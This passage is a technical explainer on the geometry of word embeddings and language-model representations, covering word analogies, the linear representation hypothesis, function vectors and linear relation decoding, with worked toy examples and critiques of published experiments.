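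The raw ratios fail because royalty multiplies the effect of gender. Near king, going from man to woman lowers the ratio by 0.2, while going from king to queen lowers it by 1.8, nine times as much. In both cases the ratio falls to a third of its value, so its logarithm falls by 1.1.

The embedding's dimensions matter too. An eigenvector of a co-occurrence table is a pattern that assigns a number to each word, for example +1 to royal words and −1 to common ones. Its eigenvalue measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. In this method, an embedding with K dimensions keeps the K patterns with the largest eigenvalues. The table of raw ratios has four:

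- a constant, the same for every word, with eigenvalue 4
- royalty, with eigenvalue 3.2
- gender, with eigenvalue 2
- royalty times gender, with eigenvalue 1.6

With only the first two dimensions, man and woman have the same vector, and so do king and queen. Adding the gender dimension makes the analogy exact, but then adding the product dimension breaks it, because a product of attributes can't be written as a sum of them. In the table of logarithms, the product has an eigenvalue of zero, so extra dimensions don't break the analogy.

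A relation should therefore appear once the embedding has enough dimensions to include its attribute, and attributes that strongly influence the surrounding words come first. In this example, as dimensions are added to a very small embedding, it separates royals from commoners before it separates men from women.

Korchinski and colleagues use the same eigenvalues to dispute Arora and colleagues' idea that the space is evenly spread. If no direction were special, all the eigenvalues of the PMI table would be equal. On Wikipedia they vary widely, and the strongest patterns have recognisable meanings that correlate with analogies. This is evidence against the idea that word vectors are scattered at random, but it weakens the averaging argument less, because that argument only requires that no direction be extremely weak. In their own embedding, Arora and colleagues found that the weakest direction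 was about a third as strong as the typical one (11 against 34.3).

### Tests of the attribute model

In simulations with eight attributes, vectors built from the logarithms of the ratios solved every analogy once they had at least eight dimensions, regardless of the attributes' strengths. Vectors built from the raw ratios did worse when the strengths varied widely, because some dimensions represented combinations of attributes before all the individual attributes were represented.

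Real languages don't have a word for every combination of attributes. Korchinski and colleagues therefore simulated twelve attributes, which allow 4,096 words, kept a random 15% of the words and added noise. Analogy accuracy was still excellent with twelve or more dimensions, but with enough extra dimensions, noise enters the vectors and the analogies fail.

They then built co-occurrence tables for 10,000 words from Wikipedia and answered the Google analogy questions with embeddings of increasing size. The analogies began to work at low dimensions. Embeddings built from logarithms of the ratios were more accurate than those built from raw ratios, and their accuracy levelled off at high dimensions, as the model predicts. They added 0.01 to every ratio to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. These results fit the theory but don't prove it, since related words moving closer together can also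 improve accuracy.

In their last test, they set the co-occurrences of the matching word pairs in each family of analogies to zero. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the gender offset, for example, does not come mainly from sentences that mention a king and a queen together. Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues had reported the same effect in 2020 after removing the pairs from the training text.

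In the model, eight binary attributes give 256 words and a co-occurrence table with 65,536 entries. Only 256 of those entries link a word to its opposite-gender partner. The others still reflect the different contexts in which male and female words appear. Deleting sentences in which the paired words appear together will therefore do little to remove a gender direction from an embedding.

### Regular relations without a constant offset

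A many-to-one relation, however regular, can have exactly equal offsets only if the embedding gives the same vector to all the items that share a target. For example, if adding the same offset r to Houston and to Dallas gives Texas both times, then Houston and Dallas must have the same vector.

Symmetric relations, such as being opposites, also can't form parallel offsets. If clean + r = dirty and dirty + r = clean, then r must be zero. Always listing the pleasant word first in a test can hide this, because the offsets may then share a direction from pleasant to unpleasant, which is a different relation from being opposites.

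The months of the year fail to form parallel offsets for another reason. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observe that how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. They prove that statistics of this kind arrange the months in a circle. On an evenly spaced circle, the step from January to February is opposite to the step from July to August and perpendicular to the step from April to May. The twelve steps add up to zero. "The following month" is a rotation by 30 degrees, which an analogy test would score as a failure. At moderate embedding dimensions, the circle remains even after every sentence that contains two months is removed.

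Nested categories form a tree. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) use WordNet, a database that links nouns in chains such as owl, bird, animal and organism. They found that words fewer links apart co-occur more often on average. For a small tree of organisms, they describe the decline in a quantity close to PMI with the curve 1.967 × exp(−1.235 × distance), which falls by about 71% with each extra link.

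If co-occurrence depends only on distance in a symmetric tree, the paper proves that the embedding separates broad branches before finer ones. In the organism tree, plant branches into flower and tree, and animal into bird and fish. On the paper's curve, the contrast between plants and animals has an eigenvalue of about 2.7, and the contrasts between flower and tree and between bird and fish have eigenvalues of about 1.8 each. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue has the same sign for every word, so it doesn't separate the branches.

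The same curve also predicts the offsets from a category to its members. The offset from animal to bird and the offset from plant to flower have a cosine of only 0.03. For animal to bird and animal to fish the cosine is 0.35, but this is because both offsets start at the same word. If the vectors for the three words were unrelated and equal in length, it would be 0.5. The relation "is a kind of" therefore produces a clear tree in the embedding but almost no common offset. This is consistent with the near-zero cosines that Fournier and colleagues found for relations of word meaning, although those also include relations other than "is a kind of".

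Nava and Wyart tested their prediction on many 15-word trees sampled from WordNet. Word vectors built from co-occurrence counts and the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, both matched the predicted patterns much better than they did after the words were shuffled. But individual pairs varied a lot around the averages, and the tests excluded words that had several senses among the candidates.

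Kiho Park and colleagues had earlier reported that, in Gemma, the difference between a narrow concept's vector and its parent's is nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector. They argued that the vectors are arranged this way because changing a bird into a fish should leave it an animal. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same right angles in vectors built only from their co-occurrence curve, so the right angles alone are not evidence that the model has a special mechanism for categories.

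### Where the predictions become unreliable

The attribute model fails when attributes depend on each other. Suppose that history books are mostly about male rulers, so that "reigned" is four times as likely near "king" as near "queen" but equally likely near "man" and "woman". This puts an error of log 4, or about 1.4, in the coordinate for "reigned". One such word would have little effect, but many words about war and government would push the king-queen offset away from the man-woman offset, and averaging would not correct it.

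Capitals probably differ from their countries in many ways that vary from one country to the next. Fournier and colleagues found that, for facts about the world, true offsets were barely more parallel than shuffled ones. In a noise-free attribute model, the true offsets between countries and capitals would all be identical, because a capital would share all its country's attributes except the one that separates cities from countries.

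A tester can check a new relation before training anything. For each of several word pairs, the tester computes log [p(c | second word) / p(c | first word)] for a few thousand frequent context words c, then checks whether the resulting lists agree across pairs. As with finished embeddings, the agreement should be clearly stronger for true pairs than for shuffled ones.

This check needs a lot of text. If chance alone would put two words together twice in a corpus, finding them together once gives a PMI of −0.7 and finding them together four times gives 0.7, but either count could be luck. If they never occur together, PMI is undefined. Arora and colleagues dropped every word that occurred fewer than 1,000 times, and Allen and Hospedales assume a corpus large enough to avoid the problem. Korchinski and colleagues add 0.01 to each ratio, which gives every unseen pair a value of about −4.6, whether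 the words tend not to occur together or are simply rare. These theories therefore give little guidance about rare words, and frequency matters in language models as well.

Words with several meanings, such as "bank", cause another error, because no single list of attributes fits all the contexts mixed together in their counts.

The proofs also don't cover transformers, only fixed vectors computed from counts of which words occur together. Nava and Wyart say that extending their theory to transformer training remains a challenge. The patterns they found in Gemma make a shared origin in word statistics plausible, but those patterns are in the model's output vectors, not its hidden states.

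## Looking for the same arithmetic inside a language model

A word's hidden state in a language model depends on the layer and the preceding text, so an experimenter testing whether Athens − Greece + China gives Beijing must first choose which hidden states to use. Even if the arithmetic works, the model may not use it to answer questions about capitals. To find out, the experimenter has to change the hidden states while the model runs.

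### Choosing the vectors

In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) ran the analogy test on Llama-2-7b, an open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. Anyone repeating the test must make the same five choices.

| Choice | What Feucht and colleagues did | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier phrase | Put the same words before every item in a task, such as "She travelled to" | A word on its own can be ambiguous |
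| Token position | Took the hidden state of the word's last token | If the model splits a word into pieces, the states of the earlier pieces can't reflect the later ones |
| Layer | Tried several layers | Early states hold little besides the word itself, and late ones increasingly reflect the word that comes next |
| Subspace | Compared raw hidden states with transformed ones | A raw state mixes meaning with spelling, grammar and much else |
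| Candidates | Searched the words in the task's own list, including the three in the question | A short list makes the right answer easier to find |

The carrier phrase must be the same for all four words. If Athens came from one sentence and Greece from another, their offset would include the difference between the sentences. A shared phrase adds roughly the same vector p to every word's vector, and since p − p + p = p, the result of the arithmetic and the expected answer both contain p. But p also makes all the vectors more similar. Subtracting the average of all the words' vectors removes p without changing any offset.

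For currencies, Feucht and colleagues used the phrase "You will have to pay in". Accuracy was much lower without it, perhaps because a word like "real" doesn't look like a currency out of context. For the capitals of well-known countries, accuracy was slightly higher without a phrase. A tester who tries several phrases and layers should choose the best combination using some of the word pairs and report accuracy on the rest, or the score will partly reflect luck.

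### Separating meaning from spelling

Raw hidden states gave mediocre results. Feucht and colleagues attribute this to interference from information irrelevant to the relation. The state for "boat" has to reflect that a boat floats, but also that the word begins with "b", rhymes with "coat" and is a singular noun.

In a toy example, each state has three numbers: one for being a capital, one for the country and one for spelling. Greece is (0, 1, 3), Athens (1, 1, −2), China (0, −1, 1) and Beijing (1, −1, 0). Athens − Greece + China is (1, −1, −4). The first two numbers match Beijing's, so the result would be exactly Beijing without the spelling number. With the spelling number included, the result has a cosine similarity of 0.77 with Athens and only 0.33 with Beijing.

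Because a real model has no single spelling coordinate to delete, Feucht and colleagues used the model's attention heads to find the relevant directions. Each layer of Llama-2-7b has 32 attention heads, which run in parallel. A head multiplies the hidden state it reads by a value matrix, which compresses 4,096 numbers into 128. It then multiplies the result by an output matrix, which expands it back to 4,096 numbers, and adds this to the residual stream. The product of the two matrices therefore determines what the head can pass on from a hidden state.

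Earlier work by Feucht and others had found two kinds of heads that copy words from earlier in a text. Concept induction heads copy a word's meaning, and token induction heads copy its exact tokens. For the new test, Feucht and colleagues added up the product matrices of the 80 strongest concept heads:

L = Σ O(h) V(h),

where V(h) is the value matrix of head h and O(h) is its output matrix. They multiplied every word's hidden state by L before doing the arithmetic. If all 80 heads were in one layer, this would give exactly what they would write together if each attended only to that word. The heads are in different layers, so the sum is a shortcut, which they justify by its success in earlier work.

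In the main comparison, illustrated by Athens − Greece + China = Beijing, the expected word was the nearest neighbour 47% of the time with raw hidden states and 80% of the time with transformed ones. For capital cities, the arithmetic was as accurate as prompting the model with five worked examples. Adding up the matrices of all the heads, instead of the selected 80, gave worse results on most tasks, so the improvement comes largely from the choice of heads. Earlier work had selected those heads for copying, so they were not fitted to the analogy questions.

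The token heads gave a second transformation, which worked better for changes in spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Plural nouns worked with either transformation. Verb forms such as "searches" worked only with the second, possibly because the ending reflects grammatical agreement and hardly changes the meaning.

One head's product matrix can carry at most 128 independent directions, but the sum of 80 such matrices covers all 4,096, so L doesn't strictly project the states onto a smaller subspace. Feucht and colleagues tested whether the arithmetic requires all those directions by keeping only the strongest. Accuracy held up with as few as 256, a sixteenth of the total.

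The arithmetic still failed on some tasks, such as matching a word to its first letter. That relation is many-to-one, so it can't have a constant offset. Present participles such as "dancing" did worse than capitals, although they look easier, and the wrong answer was often one of the words in the question. Feucht and colleagues did not expect the arithmetic to work for opposites such as "possible" and "impossible", because being opposites is a symmetric relation. That explanation is incomplete, because this test always lists the plain word first. Adding "un-" or "im-" is a one-way relation, which could in principle have a constant offset.

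### What a short candidate list hides

The 80% isn't comparable with accuracy on the standard analogy test. Word2vec programs usually search a whole vocabulary for the answer, but Feucht and colleagues searched only the words in the task. The currency task has 30 countries, so there are at most 60 candidates, and a random guess is right about once in 60 tries. But they kept the input words in the list, which makes their test harder than the standard one in that respect.

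The list for capitals contains only countries and their capitals. Because Shanghai isn't on it, the test can't distinguish a sum that leads to China's capital from one that leads to Chinese cities in general. Adding large cities that aren't capitals would make the test more informative.

Feucht and colleagues also report no comparison with shuffled pairs. Fournier and colleagues found that word-vector offsets for facts about the world mostly lead from one region of the space to another. To check for this in hidden states, a tester can replace Athens − Greece with a mismatched pair such as Paris − Greece before adding China. If the result is Beijing just as often, the offset contains only the general step from countries to capitals, and the sum reaches Beijing rather than another capital because China and Beijing are already close together.

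### An update that turns Poland into Warsaw

The model could store words in this arrangement without ever adding a capital-city vector itself. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for such an addition in small and large models of the time. They showed GPT2-Medium, which has 24 layers, one example and then asked it for the capital of Poland. In the logit lens, the most probable next word was "Poland" for several layers, then abruptly changed to "Warsaw" at layer 19. The feed-forward network at that layer caused the change by adding its output to the hidden state.

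To test whether this output was specific to Poland, they saved it and ran the model on a nonsense text that repeated the words "table mug free China". The text gave no hint of capitals, and the model would normally have continued with "China". When they replaced the outputs of the feed-forward networks in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, "Beijing" became the most probable next word.

They did the same with vectors for capitalizing a word and for putting a verb in the past tense.

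| Task | Expected word ranked first | Saved vector had no real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Lower case to upper case | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Present to past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

In many of the remaining cases, the expected word rose in rank but did not reach first place. For capitals, its average rank improved from roughly tenth to third. The improvement was about as large for irregular verbs as for regular ones, so the past-tense vector must do more than add "-ed".

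These results show that part of the update is the same for different countries, but not that this part is enough on its own, since it put the right capital first in only about a fifth of cases. The model sometimes named the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. A vector that moves the state towards capitals in general would cause this kind of error when the model only weakly associates a country with its capital. Merullo and colleagues suspect such weak associations in the cases where the vector had no effect. Each saved vector also came from a single prompt, so it may have contained something specific to Warsaw. Averaging over many countries would give a cleaner estimate of the shared part.

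The update also depends on whether the prompt already contains the answer. If the prompt has stated that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, the "Poland" stage disappears and "Warsaw" comes up earlier, apparently because attention copies it. A model can therefore give the same correct answer with or without the additive step. Merullo and colleagues confirmed the difference by removing 24 feed-forward networks from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, in a task about the colours of objects. Accuracy fell by 17% when the model could copy the answer from the prompt, and by 73%, to 1%, when it had to capitalize the colour word.

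### Which relations show the additive step

Merullo and colleagues then looked at six more relations in GPT2-Medium. Three were not one-to-one: person to nationality, country to language, and animal to category. For these three, the logit lens did not show the input word rising before the answer. The model named nationalities correctly 73% of the time, so poor accuracy can't explain the missing pattern.

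They conclude that the mechanism applies only to one-to-one relations. But being one-to-one isn't sufficient, because the results for plural nouns were mostly negative. Adding "un-" to an adjective did show the pattern, which is another reason to doubt that symmetry explains why Feucht and colleagues' opposites failed. The evidence on the six relations is also weaker than that from the China experiment, because it rests on words the logit lens could decode, and a model might add a vector to a state the lens can't decode.

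In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, saved vectors worked well for capitalizing words but only weakly for naming capital cities and forming past tenses. Merullo and colleagues had to choose the layers by hand, so the weak results may mean that they missed a better setting, or that GPT-J solves these tasks in a less general way.

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, offer a theory of how training could produce such an update. In a simplified version of their model, a country is 0.1a + b and its capital is a + b, where a and b are perpendicular vectors of equal length that represent the task and the particular country. Adding a to the country gives 1.1a + b, which raises its cosine similarity with the capital from 0.77 to 0.999. They prove that a small transformer can learn to retrieve a by training on questions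 and answers. In their setting, training on bare word pairs leads to memorization instead. Because they build their data so that addition gives the right answer, the proof can't show how common such relations are in real text. They limit their claim to some factual questions with single-token answers.

### Vectors that trigger a task

A prompt such as "big: small, hot: cold, clean:" gets a model to continue with "dirty", although nothing in it names the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a few attention heads carry a summary of the task. They extracted it in four steps:

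1. Run the model on many prompts for one task and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Run the model on similar prompts with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. During these runs, replace one head's output with its average from the first step and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Find the heads with the largest effect across all tasks and add up their average outputs for the task in question.

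The sum, taken over ten attention heads in GPT-J, is the task's function vector. When GPT-J was given a single word without any examples, adding the vector to the hidden state about a third of the way through the layers raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model had answered correctly with ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger.

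Adding the same function vector produces the answer for many different inputs, much as adding the same offset does in word analogies. When Todd and colleagues asked GPT-J to continue "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", adding a single antonym vector raised the share of cases in which it gave the antonym from 0.3% to 67.7%. This vector can't be an offset between words, because the same offset would have to lead from "big" to "small" and also from "small" to "big".

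The layers after the addition must therefore do something different depending on the word. This fits the finding that function vectors worked in early and middle layers but had almost no effect near the end. A plain offset towards the answer should work even in the last layers, because the residual stream carries it straight to the output. The saved vectors in Merullo and colleagues' experiment did work in late layers. The two kinds of vector may act in sequence, with a function vector selecting the task and a later feed-forward update producing the answer.

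Todd and colleagues also tested whether a function vector only makes certain words more probable. When they decoded the capital-city vector into words, the top results included Moscow, Bangkok and Paris. They then built a second vector that gave the same probabilities for the top 100 words. This copy reached 58.1% accuracy on capitals, compared with 83.2% for the original, and 4.8% on antonyms, compared with 48.2%. Favouring the right class of words evidently accounts for much of the capital-city vector's effect but hardly any of the antonym vector's.

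Function vectors can also sometimes form parallelograms. Todd and colleagues took the vector for naming the capital of the first country in a list, subtracted the vector for copying the first item and added the vector for copying the last. The resulting vector should make the model name the capital of the last country. In GPT-J it did so 60% of the time, compared with 32% for a prompt with ten examples. The same arithmetic worked only 7% of the time for antonyms and 6% for French translations. These parallelograms relate tasks, and they don't depend on whether countries and capitals themselves form parallelograms.

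### Relations that are linear but not constant offsets

An offset is the simplest kind of linear relation. A broader kind multiplies the subject's vector s by a matrix W and then adds a vector b:

R(s) = Ws + b.

If W leaves every vector unchanged, the map only adds the offset b. Other matrices can represent relations that no constant offset can. For example, if Houston is (1, 3), Dallas is (1, −2) and Texas is (1, 0), the offsets from the cities to the state are (0, −3) and (0, 2), which point in opposite directions. A matrix that keeps the first number and sets the second to zero takes both cities to Texas. Other matrices could swap opposites by reversing a sign, or rotate each month to the next. A relation that fails the analogy test may therefore still be linear in this broader sense.

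In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this for 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J. In "Miles Davis plays the", the subject vector is the hidden state at the end of "Davis" in a middle layer. The output is the final hidden state, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The steps in between are not linear, but they may be nearly linear over a small range. The researchers therefore calculated the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each number in the output changes with each number in the subject vector. They averaged it over eight examples of the relation to obtain W, then scaled W up because it underestimated the size of the changes.

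For vectors of 4,096 numbers, W has almost 16.8 million entries, far too many to learn from eight examples. The Jacobian method avoids this problem by taking W from the model's own derivatives. Hernandez and colleagues also fitted a linear regression to the same number of examples, and it reproduced the model's answers less well. A constant offset, estimated as the average difference between output and subject vectors, also did worse. The Jacobian method itself did worse when they applied it to the fixed input embeddings, so the earlier layers evidently add information about the subject that the relation depends on.

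For 48% of the relations, the linear map gave the same answer as the full model for a majority of subjects. It did not fit others, such as the relation from a company to its CEO. Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that GPT-J had answered correctly, so the model could name those CEOs, but apparently not by a nearly linear step. They also counted an answer as matching if its first token was right, which may overstate the agreement for some long names.

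A map might match the model's answers without describing how the model produces them. To test this, the researchers used the map in reverse to calculate how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the output would become "guitar". They put the changed vector into the model and checked whether "guitar" became its top prediction. They call the success rate of such edits causality. This test is stricter than matching answers, because the rest of the model has to produce the output calculated from the map.

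### How often the model has seen the pair

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked why some relations fit a linear map and others don't. For 25 factual relations, they counted how often each subject occurred together with its answer in the training text of GPT-J and of two OLMo models, whose makers publish the training data and intermediate versions of each model.

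In the OLMo models, the average number of times a relation's subjects and answers occurred together had a correlation of 0.82 with causality, compared with 0.66 for how often the subjects occurred and 0.59 for the answers. Linear maps with a causality above 0.9 formed consistently once subjects and answers had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. Some relations passed 0.9 with fewer occurrences. The stage of training made little difference, because relations with enough occurrences already fitted well in early versions of the model.

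The larger OLMo model needed fewer occurrences, but three models are too few to establish an effect of size. The study is also correlational, so showing that frequency causes linearity would require changing the counts in the training text and retraining the model. Models answer questions about frequently mentioned facts more accurately, and accuracy was strongly correlated with the quality of the linear map. But Merullo and colleagues could predict how often a term had occurred in training much better from the map's quality than from the model's accuracy and output probabilities alone, which suggests that the map reflects more than accuracy.

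For word vectors, frequency matters because rare pairs give unreliable PMI values. The 2025 study doesn't show that the same mechanism operates in transformers, but a test set full of famous people and large countries will still make a relation look more linear than it is for obscure ones. Lee and colleagues' survey lists the linear representation of company and CEO as "not found", citing the 2025 study. That result comes from a few models and one way of fitting the map, and a model trained on more business news might give a different one.

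### Parallelograms in the answers but not in the states

Liu and colleagues took the analogy problems for their language models from a study by Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, who had collected more than 26,000 human answers by 2020. C + B − A predicted people's most common answers fairly well, but the cruder rule of picking something similar to C fit the full set of answers better.

Liu and colleagues found the same for language models, though the gap was smaller. They ranked about 2.2 million words by each rule and checked how many of the actual answers were in the top 0.1%. For the models' answers, 86% were in the top 0.1% by the parallelogram rule and 89% by similarity to C. For people's answers, the figures were 78% and 84%. However, the parallelogram explained the quality of answers better. Raters tended to prefer a model's answers when they fitted the parallelogram more closely than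 people's answers to the same problem did. There was no such preference for answers with greater similarity to C.

All these measurements use GloVe vectors, which played no part in producing the answers. So Liu and colleagues also measured how parallel the offsets were in hidden states from every fourth layer of four open models. In a regression on human ratings, the coefficient for parallelism was 0.193 with GloVe vectors. With the models' states for isolated words, it was 0.094 for Gemma-3-27B and between 0.033 and 0.041 for the other three models. States from within the full analogy did even worse. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models needn't represent analogies as parallelograms to produce answers that fit a parallelogram.

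However, that test used hidden states taken directly from the residual stream, and in Llama-2-7b much of the structure in such raw states appeared only after Feucht and colleagues' transformation. The same interference could partly explain the weak link to human ratings, which could be tested by repeating the measurement with concept heads from the four models. Even a strong link would not show how the models choose their answers. To find that out, an experimenter would have to change the states for A or B along the relevant offset and check whether the fourth word changes as the parallelogram predicts.

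## Testing the claim that a concept is a direction

Inside language models, some relations fit a constant offset and others don't fit even a linear map. Whether such results support or refute the linear representation hypothesis depends on which version of it is being tested. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. The phrase spread after Nelson Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. Lewis Smith pointed out in 2024 that this could mean either that all the features a network uses are directions (the strong form) or that some are (the weak form).

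A single counterexample refutes the claim that all features are directions, but no counterexample can refute the weaker claim that some are, because its defender can reply that the feature in question isn't one of them. Success with one feature is also little evidence about another feature or a later model. The claim therefore has to be tested for one feature in one model at a time.

A test of this claim must also show whether the model uses the feature or a probe can merely read it. The probe's score can't show this, because adding a vector αv to a hidden state h raises the score h · v by α times the squared length of v, whatever the later layers do.

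### Black and white, or mine and yours

The way a tester defines a feature can determine whether the test finds a linear direction. Lee and colleagues give the example of a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white pieces. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on this network, and the probes reached 99% accuracy at telling whether a piece belonged to the current player or the opponent. Probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones reached only 62–75%, which on its own would look like evidence that the network encodes the board non-linearly.

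A toy example shows how a linear probe can fail to find a piece's colour even when the hidden state determines it. Let the hidden state hold two numbers: m is 1 if the piece belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and t is 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The value of m alone separates the player's pieces from the opponent's. A piece is black when m × t = 1, so black pieces lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white pieces at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line puts more than three of these four points on the correct side. The difference between the two colours' means is zero, because both average to (0, 0).

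The toy state contains everything needed to work out the colour, so a failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is missing. Lee and colleagues cite work by Jennifer White and colleagues, who recovered sentence structure more accurately with a non-linear probe than with comparable linear ones.

### Circles, spirals and rings

Relabelling the feature doesn't always produce a single direction. In the survey's counterexamples, weekdays and months form circles in the middle layers of GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B. Numbers used in two-digit addition form spirals in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. A recurrent network stores a token's position in concentric rings.

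If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. Along the direction from the centre to Monday, Monday is at 1 and both Sunday and Tuesday are at 0.62. A threshold of 0.8 picks out only Monday, and six more probes can do the same for the other days. But no single direction gives the day of the week, because Sunday and Tuesday have the same value along Monday's direction.

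The circle still lies in a flat plane. The title of Joshua Engels and colleagues' 2024 paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, allows for features that are linear in two dimensions. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, also consider the circle compatible with linearity, as long as the claim is about a plane instead of a line.

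A spiral combines a line with a circle. If numbers are arranged along a spiral staircase that makes one full turn every ten numbers, height gives the size of a number and the angle gives its last digit. Adding 10 is then a constant offset straight up, but adding 1 also turns the point by 36 degrees, so the direction of that step depends on the starting number.

Rings are harder to reconcile with linearity. Suppose position 1 lies on a ring of radius 1 and position 2 on a ring of radius 2, both centred on the same point. The two averages coincide, so the difference of means is zero. No straight line can separate the rings, because the outer one surrounds the inner one. The length of the vector gives the position exactly, but no weighted sum of its coordinates does. This refutes the strong form for neural networks in general, but the network studied wasn't a transformer, so the strong form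 could still hold for today's language models.

### From word pairs to a probe and an intervention

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three meanings of the claim that a concept is linear. It can mean that all word pairs that differ only in the concept share a direction, that a linear probe can measure the concept, or that adding a vector changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts. They prove how these three meanings are connected.

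"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" defines a concept as something that can vary on its own, such as gender, and describes it by pairs like king and queen. Two concepts are "causally separable" if every combination of their values exists. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable because king, queen, roi and reine cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, since a word can't be both French and Russian.

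Let h be the final hidden state and u(y) the output vector of word y. The model's softmax divides every word's score by the same sum, which cancels when we compare two words:

log [p(queen) / p(king)] = h · (u(queen) − u(king)).

If the offsets of all gender pairs are positive multiples of one direction g, then h · g measures how strongly the model favours the feminine word, up to a scale that differs between pairs. The shared direction is therefore also a probe, and it has an advantage over a trained one. If French texts were mostly about men, a trained probe could learn to treat French as a sign of maleness, but a direction computed from word pairs would not.

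Changing one concept in a model's output without changing others generally requires a different vector from the concept's offset. Suppose the output vectors are (0, 0) for king, (1, 0) for queen, (1, 1) for roi and (2, 1) for reine. The gender offset is then (1, 0) and the offset from English to French is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the hidden state raises the log-odds of queen over king by 1, but it also raises the log-odds of roi over king by 1, which shifts the model toward French. Adding (1, −1) has the same effect on gender but doesn't affect language, because its dot product with (1, 1) is zero.

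To find such a vector without listing every other concept, Park and colleagues use the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how the coordinates vary together across the vocabulary. Their causal inner product replaces the ordinary dot product of two offsets a and b with

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ b,

and the intervention vector for a concept with direction g is Cov(u)⁻¹ g. In the toy vocabulary, the inverse covariance matrix has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). It turns the gender offset (1, 0) into (4, −4), which points the same way as the (1, −1) found above. The causal inner product of the gender and language offsets is 0, although their ordinary cosine is 0.71.

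The formula assumes that, for a randomly chosen vocabulary word, the value of one concept gives no information about the value of a separable concept. The toy vocabulary satisfies this because each combination of gender and language has exactly one word. If reine is removed, the formula gives (6, −3), which raises the log-odds of queen by 6 and those of roi by 3, so the intervention again changes language as well as gender. The assumption also leaves the scale of each dimension undetermined. Park and colleagues set every scale to 1 and say they have no principle for choosing the values.

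### What the tests on Llama 2 found

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Llama-2-7b, taking many of the word pairs from BATS. For each concept, they measured how well each pair's offset matched the average offset of the other pairs. For 26 concepts, true pairs matched much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was the relation from a thing to its part, such as bus and seats. Some averages rest on very few pairs. Gender had 11, partly because the model splits words like "princess" into pieces, and the prefix "un-" had five.

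Random words are a weaker control than Fournier and colleagues' shuffled pairs, so the result for capitals may reflect only the general difference between countries and capitals.

As the theory predicts, the direction from French to Spanish, computed from word pairs alone, separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, and the gender direction did not.

Park and colleagues tested the intervention on 15 sentence openings for which the model's most likely next word was "king". After "Long live the", adding the gender vector at a strength of 0.2 made "queen" the most likely word, and at 0.4 "king" was no longer in the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely word at 0.4 was "woman", followed by "queen". The intervention hardly changed the probability of "king" relative to "King".

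After this hidden state, the model only computes dot products with the output vectors, so the rise of "queen" over "king" is nearly a consequence of the algebra. The steady capitalization and the change in the top word across the whole vocabulary are better evidence, because the concept's definition doesn't guarantee either result.

### Right angles that cost nothing

Park and colleagues also found that most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, which they took as support for their formula. But random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, or about 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-2-7b.

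Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, add that multiplying by the inverse covariance pushes vectors even further apart. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, this step could make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, whatever the tokens meant. Invented categories would then pass the test, such as "bleggs" for the letters a, b and c and "rubes" for d, e and f.

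*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, extends the method to concepts without an opposite, such as being an animal. It reported right angles in category trees, which Nava and Wyart later reproduced from word co-occurrence alone. Golechha and colleagues reran the paper's code on Gemma-2B and found similar right angles for joy and sadness, for categories filled with unrelated objects, and for random, untrained output vectors.

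They did not rerun the 27 concepts on Llama 2, but the argument applies to those too. One would expect a cosine near zero between gender and language even without any structure. Park and colleagues' comparison on Gemma-2B is weaker evidence for the same reason. Ordinary cosines failed to separate the concepts there and causal ones succeeded, but the inverse covariance would also have separated invented concepts.

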